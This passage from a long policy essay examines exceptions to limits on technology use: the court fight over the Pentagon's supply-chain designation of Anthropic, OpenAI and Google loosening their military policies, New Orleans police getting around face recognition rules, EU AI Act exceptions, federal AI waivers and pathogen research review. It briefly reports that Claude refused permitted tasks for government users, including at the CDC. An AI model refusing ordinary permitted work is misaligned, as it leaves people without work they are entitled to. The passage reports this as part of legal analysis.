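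On August 27 the California court ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against the company for its criticism and had punished it without first giving it a hearing. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but not that it could impose these penalties.

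On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law requires no bad motive, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The majority also reasoned that although Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, the Pentagon would need new versions, each of which Anthropic would shape in training.

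Judge Henderson dissented, reasoning that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage. In the judge's view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

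The rulings are formally compatible because they apply different laws, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But they conflict on why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the D.C. Circuit majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept giving it work and moved against it only when it rejected the contract term. The California court pointed instead to Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised the risk.

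The timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the designation. It doesn't explain why the punishment was so severe, since a customer who can't agree on terms usually buys from someone else.

The courts also differed over how much trouble Anthropic's restrictions had caused. In California the government relied repeatedly on refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit stressed a dispute over an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government did not dispute this in California. The executive's question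 is weak evidence that a company would stop its software from working, but it does show why a commander might worry about contract terms that the two sides could read differently during an operation.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to contest the California ruling as well. In early December the Pentagon could therefore still exclude Claude under the 2018 law, although it had lost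 under section 3252.

### Who decides which lawful uses to allow

A serious democratic argument supports the government's position. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither can remove Amodei. If every vendor wrote its own rules of war, the military would have to fight under differing private restrictions that no legislature had approved. The military also needs to know in advance that its tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

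Anthropic's case for keeping some limits in any contract begins with the point that almost everything is lawful where Congress has not legislated. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own directive, which it can rewrite without a vote. Its lawyers would often apply an "all lawful uses" clause in secret, and a court might never review their decisions. So the clause gives elected lawmakers less power than the democratic argument suggests, and gives department officials more. Anthropic also knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, and a manufacturer that thinks its product is unfit for a task has a good reason not to sell it for that task.

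The democratic argument works well against a vendor that wants to approve operations one at a time, but it is much weaker against two limits that the customer knew about before it signed. Anthropic wasn't stopping the Pentagon from buying autonomous weapons elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. But because Anthropic's limits apply only to its own model, they give Americans who fear mass surveillance little protection if a competitor will do the work.

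Henderson expected the dispute to also affect the competitor that replaces Anthropic, since that company must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the majority's reading stands, a company can still write limits into a Pentagon contract, but it risks losing much more than that contract.

### OpenAI and Google rewrite their rules

OpenAI and Google changed their general rules before any of this happened.

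| | OpenAI, January 2024 | Google, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No weapons whose "principal purpose" is to injure people, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" |
| New wording | Don't "harm yourself or others" or "develop or use weapons" | Human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
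| Reason given | A clearer policy, and room for national security work that fits the company's mission | Global competition over AI, in which democracies should lead |

OpenAI stopped listing military use as a forbidden category but kept a ban on weapons. At first it described the new text as a clearer version of the old one. After The Intercept reported that the words "military and warfare" had gone, OpenAI added that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it had not been clear whether the old policy allowed this.

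Larger military projects followed. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. On February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced another deal with the Pentagon.

OpenAI said that this agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published allowed "all lawful purposes", and its limit on autonomous weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance a few days later. In an internal memo that the California court describes, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His phrase should be discounted somewhat, since he runs a rival company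 that had just lost its place at the Pentagon. But the two approaches do differ, because the Pentagon can loosen a limit that depends on its own policy by changing that policy.

The companies' general rules had already differed in a similar way. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* contrasts Anthropic's broad restriction on domestic surveillance with OpenAI's rule against "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might permit any monitoring that the law authorizes.

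Google pledged in 2018 not to design or deploy AI for a list of applications, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The pledge covered Google's own conduct and set no rules for customers. Google said at the time that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue, and warned that the list of excluded applications might change.

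On February 4, 2025, Google dropped its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons built to injure people. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, said that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". That is a reason to work with armies, but it doesn't explain why Google should no longer rule out such weapons, since the old pledge already allowed plenty of military work.

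### Exceptions, pressure or a change of mind

Three explanations could fit these changes. A company might grant exceptions until they seem normal and then relax the general rule to match. Outside pressure might produce both the exceptions and the new rule. Or the company might decide that its old rule was a mistake and openly replace it.

OpenAI's case is the best evidence that exceptions came before policy changes, but it is weak. In August 2023, five months before OpenAI changed its policy, DARPA announced a cybersecurity competition that OpenAI supported. By OpenAI's own account, it took on work that its rule may have forbidden, then changed the rule to clearly allow it. But a sensible company would also do this after noticing that its rule banned too much, and few people who worry about military AI would object to fixing flaws in open-source software.

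OpenAI made the January 2024 change mostly in the open, but it explained the military part only after reporters had found it, which was an important defect. No public document shows whether the Pentagon or another defense customer had asked for the new wording. Pressure from Hegseth can't explain the change, because the "any lawful use" order came two years later, but that pressure may well have shaped the 2026 contract.

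There is no public sign that Google made an exception to its weapons pledge before withdrawing it. Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract in 2022, but the pledge had never excluded military customers as such. Competition is a better explanation for the withdrawal, and Google itself cited it. OpenAI had dropped its military ban almost 13 months earlier, and Anthropic had since begun making exceptions for intelligence agencies. Google made the decision publicly and gave a reason, so the withdrawal counts as a revision, even though the reason was too general to explain much of what the company removed. Google hasn't disclosed whether a particular contract was at stake.

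Anthropic is harder to classify because it didn't change its general policy to match its exceptions. Within the Pentagon contract, however, the permitted uses expanded from intelligence analysis to include offensive cyber operations. If that happened before fall 2025, Anthropic extended the exceptions before the Pentagon demanded an end to all restrictions; if it happened later, pressure is the likelier cause. Anthropic's agreement to drop most of the remaining limits clearly came after the Pentagon's demand.

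Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits suggests that one exception does not inevitably lead to the next. Both limits were in the Pentagon's version of the policy from the start, and Anthropic kept them when dropping them would have saved its contracts. But the 2024 exceptions did make the later dispute more likely. They helped bring Claude into military systems, and once commanders relied on it, the remaining limits mattered far more to the Pentagon. If Anthropic had refused all intelligence work in 2024, Hegseth would have had much less reason to care what its usage policy prohibited.

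## Exceptions to legal limits on government use of AI

Laws on how public agencies use AI apply whatever the vendor agrees to, unlike the usage policies that defense agencies negotiated with AI companies. An official who wants an exception has to find one in the law or persuade lawmakers to add it. New Orleans lets police request face recognition searches when they investigate violent crimes. The European Union lets its member states allow live face recognition in public places for a few listed purposes, if a court or independent authority approves. US civilian agencies can waive some of the safeguards they must otherwise apply to AI that affects people's rights or safety.

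### New Orleans replaces a ban with approved requests

The New Orleans City Council banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. A month earlier, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023), a local news site had revealed that, despite years of denials, the city was using the technology, apparently without the police superintendent's knowledge. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that the first draft of the law would also have created approval procedures, oversight and regular reports for every part of the city's surveillance system. The council removed those provisions, so it passed a categorical ban on face recognition without the reporting that might have exposed violations.

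In July 2022 the council lifted the ban by four votes to two. Violent crime had risen sharply, and the police force had shrunk to its smallest size in decades. The mayor, the police and the NOLA Coalition, a group of local businesses and nonprofits, had pressed for the change. Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a council member, was now district attorney and supported lifting it.

The New Orleans City Council's reversal was a revision, because the council voted in public and gave crime as its reason. The evidence that face recognition would help was thin. *ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance* says that the police and the ordinance's own sponsors had admitted having no evidence that the technology would reduce violence. It also objects that the ordinance required neither warrants nor data on how police used face recognition.

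The council dealt with the second complaint two weeks later. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) describes an ordinance that requires the police to report every quarter how many searches they requested, whom they were looking for and whether they made an arrest. The ordinance also forbids them to use face recognition to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults.

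The sponsors had wanted a judge or magistrate to approve each request. The judges objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked or how police would use it. The council dropped the requirement and invited the court to join a working group instead. The city therefore got regular reports but no independent approval of requests.

To request a search, an officer fills in a form and sends a still image to a state-run center in Baton Rouge where police agencies share data. Examiners there use AI software to compare the image with a database of photos, and they report a match only if at least two of them agree. Department policy allows these requests only for violent crimes and missing people.

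### What the police reported

The first figures, covering October 1, 2022 to July 1, 2023, included 15 police requests. Police canceled one because they had identified the suspect another way, and another failed because it concerned identity fraud, which is not a violent crime.

The other 13 searches produced five matches. Police classed two as "bad matches". In a third case, they arrested a different man and noted that the matched person had not been in the area during the homicide. The last two cases were still open. Police arrested none of the people the software had matched.

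All 15 requests concerned Black people, 14 of them men. A summary by NCJA, a criminal justice association, shows much the same pattern for the period up to August 2023. Council member JP Morrell, who had voted against lifting the ban, called the system "wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist". Fifteen requests are too few to tell whether the pattern came from bias in whom police chose to search for or from the mix of suspects in their cases. Whatever the cause, the pattern matters because several studies have found that face recognition makes more mistakes with people who aren't white. In 2022, the sheriff's office in neighboring Jefferson Parish used face recognition to get an arrest warrant for a man in Georgia, who spent a week in jail for a robbery he had nothing to do with.

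Later results were no better. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, a federally required audit counted 19 requests in 2023 and one useful match, and investigators were reluctant to ask again. By May 2025, the police had told the council of only one case since October 2022 in which a search had contributed to an arrest.

These reports are much more informative than anything AI companies publish about their access programs. An outsider could count the requests, see their outcomes and learn why one failed. But anyone who relied on the reports would have concluded that New Orleans police hardly used face recognition.

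### Live alerts outside the process

That conclusion was wrong. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that officers had been getting live alerts from a private network since early 2023. Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had more than 200 cameras that compared passersby with Lagarde's own watch list. When the software found a match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. In 2023 Project NOLA described the list as containing more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals".

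The 2022 ordinance permitted searches for specific suspects in violent crimes but ruled out face recognition as a "surveillance tool" for tracking people in public. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that it also didn't allow live face recognition by an outside organization. The police bypassed both the ordinance's conditional restriction on searches of still images and its categorical limit on live tracking.

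Project NOLA claimed in Facebook posts that the cameras played a role in at least 34 arrests. At least four of the people arrested were charged only with nonviolent crimes. In most of the cases for which the police released detailed records, officers did not mention face recognition in their reports, so defendants had little chance of contesting the match. The police included none of the arrests in their reports to the council.

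Williams, the district attorney, argued that the police had broken no rule. They didn't own the cameras or have a contract with Lagarde, and in Williams's view a tip from Lagarde was no different from a neighbor reporting what she saw from her window. That might be true of an unprompted tip, but police often went to Lagarde first. In one 2024 case, a detective sent Lagarde pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Lagarde used face recognition to find a possible name, and the detective used the name to find photos and get a warrant. Lagarde then added the man to the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him and alerted police.

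Police sergeant David Barnes replied that the detective had asked only for video, not for the suspect's location, and that Lagarde sometimes exaggerates the technology's role. Even by that account, the detective acted on a name from a face search that had bypassed the request form and the state examiners.

The use of live alerts was leakage, since the council had not changed its criteria and the police had not asked it to. The official route seems to have been part of the cause. Investigators had complained that it took too long and rarely found anyone, while Lagarde offered immediate results with no form. Project NOLA's figure of 34 arrests helps explain why officers preferred its cameras, but it doesn't prove that the cameras worked better, because nobody can verify it or tell how many people Project NOLA misidentified.

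The Post had earlier reported that officers in Austin and San Francisco also got around local bans, in their case by asking colleagues in neighboring towns to run searches for them.

### The council declines to legalize the cameras

The Post began asking for records about the automated alerts in February 2025. In April, after a captain had raised the problem, Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn the alerts off. Council members Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green then proposed an ordinance to legalize live face recognition. According to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*, the ordinance would have let police use it to locate wanted people, missing people and suspects in violent crimes.

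Supporters argued mainly that the technology would help police respond quickly. The proposal called it "critical" and cited the escape of ten inmates from a local jail that May, StateScoop reported. The NOLA Coalition, which by then had more than 600 members, wanted police to be able to respond immediately to such events, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA facial recognition back on table for New Orleans police*. Kirkpatrick preferred a city-run system that did not involve Project NOLA and that police could not use to identify people at a protest.

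Opponents doubted the system's accuracy and feared how it could be used. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* that no public log showed how often the cameras had been wrong. Bolts' *New Orleans live facial recognition and immigration* warned that federal immigration agencies could get the data. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, objected that a private group does not have to hand over evidence as the police do. Lagarde answered that the businesses hosting the cameras could switch them off if Project NOLA ever violated public trust, though this gives the people being scanned no way to switch them off.

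The need for speed is a persuasive argument for an exception when police are looking for an escaped prisoner, because they already know who they are looking for and would gain nothing by waiting for examiners to compare still images. It is a poor argument for using a list of 30,000 people that one private citizen compiles. The council could have written an exception that covered escaped prisoners without allowing such a list.

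Live use would also have been harder to report. Each search an officer requests creates a record, but a live camera scans everyone who walks past, and most scans produce nothing that anyone would think to count. The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of ‘facial surveillance’* (2025) raised this difficulty with the proposal. A useful report would need to include the size of the watch list and the number of alerts, false alerts and arrests.

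The council postponed the discussion several times, and Thomas withdrew the ordinance in August 2025, so the 2022 limits stayed in place. His mayoral campaign cited the need for more study and a new state law on immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

### After the pause

Kirkpatrick's order stopped the alerts on officers' phones but not the scanning. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts, and Lagarde said in May 2025 that they passed on the locations of wanted people by phone, text and email. According to Axios, the group was also still sending matches to state police and federal agencies in September.

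Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, cites police emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained. They show that officers sent Lagarde photos in November 2025 so that Project NOLA could find suspects. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". Stanley, who works for the ACLU, presumed in April 2026 that the practice was continuing. This is a reasonable guess, but the emails can't confirm it because the police had released no records from after November.

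The department's response to Wollenweber's complaint about the officers who had sent photos is more worrying than the emails. According to Stanley, the department dismissed the complaint on the ground that asking Project NOLA to find someone was not a "use" of face recognition. Officers hiding such requests is leakage, but the department's decision that the requests don't count comes close to erosion. The council had considered changing the rule only months before but left it unchanged.

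The New Orleans Police Department's undated draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would tighten the paperwork for searches. A lieutenant or higher-ranking officer would normally approve each request in writing. The request form would serve as a sworn statement that the officer had exhausted other reasonable ways to identify the person. Outside organizations could run searches only under a written agreement, and Project NOLA has had no formal contract with the city. Officers would log who made and approved each request, which crime justified it, and whether it led to a match or an arrest. The log has no entry for matches that turned out to be wrong, although these were among the most useful facts in the 2023 figures.

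The draft would also let police use face recognition to locate someone, for example when they have a warrant for that person's arrest. An operations manual can't override an ordinance, so the police would probably need the council's approval before running live searches under this provision.

By August 2026 the council had also voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). These reports will be useful for flights that the police log. The face recognition reports had a similar design, but they entirely missed officers' use of the technology because the system belonged to someone else.

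### The EU's ban on live identification

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in publicly accessible places. The term covers software that identifies people at a distance, usually by their faces, as they pass a camera. The Act counts a search as real-time even with a short delay, so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes.

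The Act lists three purposes for which a member state may allow it:

- a targeted search for a missing person or for a victim of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years in prison

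For any other purpose, the ban has no exceptions. A court cannot, for example, authorize live face recognition to catch a shoplifter, a case given in the European Commission's guidelines and reported in Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The guidelines, which aren't binding, also rule out broad, untargeted scanning for possible suspects. Project NOLA's watch list would almost certainly fail that test.

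Even for the listed purposes, police need two kinds of permission. First, their country must pass a law allowing the exception. Member states can choose whether to pass such a law, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. They can also allow fewer exceptions than the Act does or, as EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points out, ban live identification by police altogether.

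Police must then get authorization for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. The approver must find, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. The authorization may cover only the period, area and people strictly necessary. Beforehand, the police must assess how the system affects fundamental rights and register it in a non-public section of an EU database.

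New Orleans's council wanted a similar judicial approval requirement in 2022 but gave up when the judges objected. An EU country can't keep the exception without requiring this approval, even if its judges feel unprepared.

### Urgent use and deletion

In a justified emergency, police may start using the AI system before getting approval, but they must request authorization without undue delay and within 24 hours at most. If the approver refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

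The rule is sensible for a kidnapping, where the victim might die if police had to wait an hour. It also limits what police can gain by exaggerating an emergency, since they must delete the evidence if authorization is refused. But officers will still remember where the cameras found someone, and they may already have made an arrest. The rule also has no effect when officers never request authorization, which was the problem in New Orleans.

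A December 2024 post on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, argued that the wording of the exceptions might let police identify people they have merely "targeted", even if those people are not formally suspects. The Act leaves the term "targeted" vague. Requiring a specific, listed purpose reduces that risk, but the judge still has a lot of discretion and will usually hear only from the police.

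### National laws and the dispute over Hungary

The Act itself does not authorize any police force to use live identification, so the exceptions exist only where national law creates them. A state that passes such a law must notify the Commission within 30 days, so the Commission should know exactly which states have done so. Verfassungsblog noted that at the end of 2024 many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had no special law on how police handle biometric data and had copied the general wording of an EU directive.

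The main dispute was over a law Hungary passed in March 2025 that allowed police to use face recognition on people attending banned events, including Pride marches. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis from a network of digital rights groups, argues that this breaches the AI Act. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, agreed. Attending a march isn't on the Act's list of serious crimes, so if the police identify marchers live, no court could authorize it.

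A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying the answer depended on whether police identified people live or searched recordings afterward, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The Act sets conditions for searching recordings but does not ban it, and the Act's rule on short delays covers a delay of minutes more clearly than an overnight one. The distinction between live and later identification could become the main way around the ban, since a marcher whom police identify the next morning loses nearly as much privacy as one they identify on the spot.

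Police must notify both the national AI Act regulator and the national data protection authority of each live use. Each year, the two regulators report the number and results of authorization decisions to the Commission, which publishes totals. In September 2025, 31 digital rights groups complained that many member states had missed the deadline for naming a regulator under the Act, as Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reported. In a country without an AI Act regulator, only the data protection authority can receive the notices.

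The dispute so far has been about what national laws permit. Totals would also be important, especially the share of requests that approvers refuse. If courts approved every request for several years, police might be bringing only strong cases, or the courts might have stopped examining requests closely. Readers couldn't tell which from the totals alone, because the Act doesn't require anyone to publish the reasons.

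### Waivers for high-impact AI in US agencies

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Software that helps decide who gets a disability benefit would normally qualify. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, so it has no bearing on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

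Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI. They have to test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who run it and keep a human responsible. They must also give people harmed by a decision a way to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the system unless it has a waiver.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the safeguards for a specific system. The officer must put the decision in writing and base it on an assessment of that system in its setting. The memorandum allows two grounds:

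- meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights
- meeting it would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"

The first ground is easy to defend. Suppose an agency uses AI to spot contaminated food and would have to switch it off for three months of extra testing. If the older method misses more contamination, the testing could make people less safe. The second ground doesn't require a benefit to the public. Almost any safeguard slows an agency down, and agency staff will tend to think their own operations are critical.

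The officer who decides works for the agency and, under the memorandum, is also responsible for promoting AI there. This makes the officer a weaker check than a court and, in one respect, weaker than a company's vetting team, which judges applicants from outside the company. The arrangement does have practical advantages, because the officer knows the system and can act quickly, and OMB could hardly study every piece of software in the government.

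The officer must keep a central record of waivers, report each one to OMB, and reassess it if the system or its use changes significantly. The officer can also revoke a waiver at any time. Agencies must publish a summary of their waivers with the justification for each. The memorandum sets no expiry date for waivers, so it falls short of ACUS's advice on duration.

Agencies can use AI without the minimum safeguards and without a waiver, so a low number of waivers would not prove that they were applying the safeguards. An agency can decide that a system isn't high-impact, even if it belongs to a category that the memorandum presumes to be. It can also run the system as a limited pilot, to which the minimum safeguards don't apply. Either choice may be correct, but an outsider who finds no published waivers would have to check these decisions too before concluding that the agency had granted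 itself no exceptions.

Agencies' yearly inventories of their AI uses make that check easier. A reader can look for systems that sound high-impact, see how the agency classified them and ask whether each has the safeguards or a waiver. The inventories leave out some sensitive uses, but they list the systems in use as well as the exceptions, which the New Orleans reports did not do.

### What an outsider could check

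The three sets of rules would give the public different information, even if officials followed them perfectly.

| | New Orleans searches | EU live identification | US federal waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The police, with state examiners running the search | A court or independent authority | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| Can an outsider count the exceptions? | Yes, if police use the official route | Yes, from yearly totals | Yes, if agencies publish every waiver |
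| Can an outsider read the reasons? | Partly: the type of crime and the outcome | No | Yes, in summary |
| Can an outsider see when each one ends? | Each request covers one search | No, although each authorization has a time limit | No, because waivers have no set end date |

Of the three sets of rules, the federal ones make the reasons for an exception easiest to read, and the EU's best ensure that someone independent has considered those reasons. Combining the two would not be difficult. A court could publish a short account of each authorization, with names removed, after the investigation ended, and an agency could put an end date on each waiver.

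None of this would have exposed the live alerts in New Orleans. The Post found them through police reports, court files, Project NOLA's Facebook posts and internal emails, none of which the ordinance had created for that purpose. Records of what a system did can reveal far more than records of what officials requested. Stanley recalls that in 2001 the ACLU used Florida's open records law to get the logs of a live face recognition system in Tampa. The logs showed many errors and no successful identifications from the police database, and the police admitted they had stopped using the software months earlier.

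In New Orleans the equivalent logs would belong to Project NOLA, a private organization, so the open records laws used to obtain the police emails do not give the public a right to see those logs. The council could forbid police to accept face recognition results from any organization that won't share its logs. It could also require officers to state in every arrest report whether face recognition helped them find the suspect, whoever owned the camera.

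## US review of dangerous pathogen research

The reports on face recognition in New Orleans included only the searches that police requested through the official process. Federal review of dangerous pathogen research has long had a similar gap. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. It later reviewed such work case by case, and in July 2026 it banned federal funding for the riskiest kind.

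Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger trait. Much of it is routine, but experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease are disputed. In two studies published in 2012, researchers modified the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The results pointed to mutations that might let the virus spread among people, which could help scientists spot a dangerous strain early. But a lab accident with such a virus could also start a pandemic.

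*High Risk Research* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found broad agreement that the work can be dangerous, but none on whether it has led directly to vaccines or drugs. Four of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought it had helped, and four disagreed. None of the literature identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, although one expert blamed it for COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt".

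### How an experiment reaches a review board

Suppose a university virologist wants to know which mutations would let a strain of bird flu infect mammals. The US rules for reviewing such research have changed several times since 2014, but the order of the steps has stayed much the same.

The virologist first decides whether the experiment fits the government's definition of risky research. A university committee then checks the containment, training and design. For higher-risk work, the virologist and the committee also write a risk mitigation plan, which might change the experiment, add security, or include tests of whether existing drugs work against the modified virus. OpenAI's biology programs similarly rely on institutions to supervise their own scientists.

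The funder, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviews the proposal next. Outside scientists judge its merit and flag hazards, and NIH staff go through a safety checklist. If the work involves a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decides whether a federal panel needs to review the proposal. If so, the applicant can accept the extra review, change or remove the part that triggers it, or submit a new proposal.

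The panel weighs the risks against the benefits and makes a recommendation, but the funder makes the final decision. If the funder pays for the project, it can make safety measures a condition of the grant. The lab then reports on its progress at least once a year.

Before the panel sees anything, the virologist, the university and the funder can each conclude that the definition doesn't apply. The definition is vague enough for them to read it narrowly without being dishonest, and each has some reason to do so. The virologist wants to do the experiment, the university wants the grant, and the funder already likes the science.

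### The 2014 pause

In October 2014 the government stopped funding gain-of-function studies that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible. The ferret studies had caused alarm, and serious safety lapses at federal labs had come to light that summer. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had sent live anthrax bacteria to another lab by mistake, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room.

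NIH identified 21 projects with experiments that fell under the pause, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. According to press reports from the end of the pause, ten projects, nearly half of the total, got exceptions. Five were influenza projects and five were MERS projects.

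Two other projects, both on bird flu and first funded in 2013, had to wait until 2018, when a new federal panel reviewed them and NIH let them continue.

Some critics think the pause missed the work that mattered most. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that NIH kept funding gain-of-function experiments with SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH has disputed that these experiments met the government's definitions. If they did, the project went ahead without the exception it needed.

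### Four projects in more than seven years

The Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework replaced the pause in 2017. Under it, a proposal went to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) if the funder "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and whose transmissibility or virulence had been enhanced. The framework did not cover naturally occurring pathogens, disease surveillance or work to develop or produce vaccines.

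The panel's criteria required that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, that the benefits of the research justify the risks, and that no safer method could answer the question equally well. The lab also had to show that it could work safely and respond quickly to an accident, and the research had to be ethically justifiable.

NIH had referred only three projects for review under these criteria by September 2022, and a total of four by July 2025. Researchers modified three of the four, or removed elements from them, to make them acceptable for funding, and the fourth was not funded. Britschgi's claim that the panel let almost all its cases proceed "without any modification" therefore conflicts with the official record that GAO cites, and the panel seems to have reviewed its cases closely.

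It is harder to know how many studies should have gone to the panel. NIH told GAO that, from late 2017 to mid-2024, it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by its rules on dual-use research. Many of these probably had nothing to do with making a pathogen worse, so dividing the four referrals by that number would not give a valid referral rate. But NIH had many opportunities to decide whether a study should go to the panel.

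### The projects nobody referred

In 2023 GAO's main criticism was that HHS had never set a standard for the words "reasonably anticipated". One official might refer an experiment with a 10% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen, while another might refer it only if the chance were above 50%. GAO concluded that HHS could not be sure it was reviewing every proposal it needed to, and recommended that it define the phrase. HHS had not done so by December 2025.

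A low number of referrals can also mean that the policy is working. Some applicants may have dropped the dangerous part of an experiment once they learned that it would trigger a federal review, and the panel's count would not include them.

Critics suspect the opposite. Britschgi points out that the Wuhan experiments never went to the P3CO panel either. P3CO also covered only research that HHS funded. In 2022, Boston University officials defended a disputed study by saying that the rules didn't apply because it wasn't federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

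To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know which proposals the funders screened and why they kept them from the panel. HHS publishes a general account of the four cases it reviewed. It also reports to the White House on other risky projects and the steps taken to make them safer, but it doesn't publish that information. FDA officials told GAO that they don't share such details because nobody requires them to. A separate program that licenses labs to hold the most dangerous pathogens does publish a yearly count of the restricted experiments it reviewed, approved and denied.

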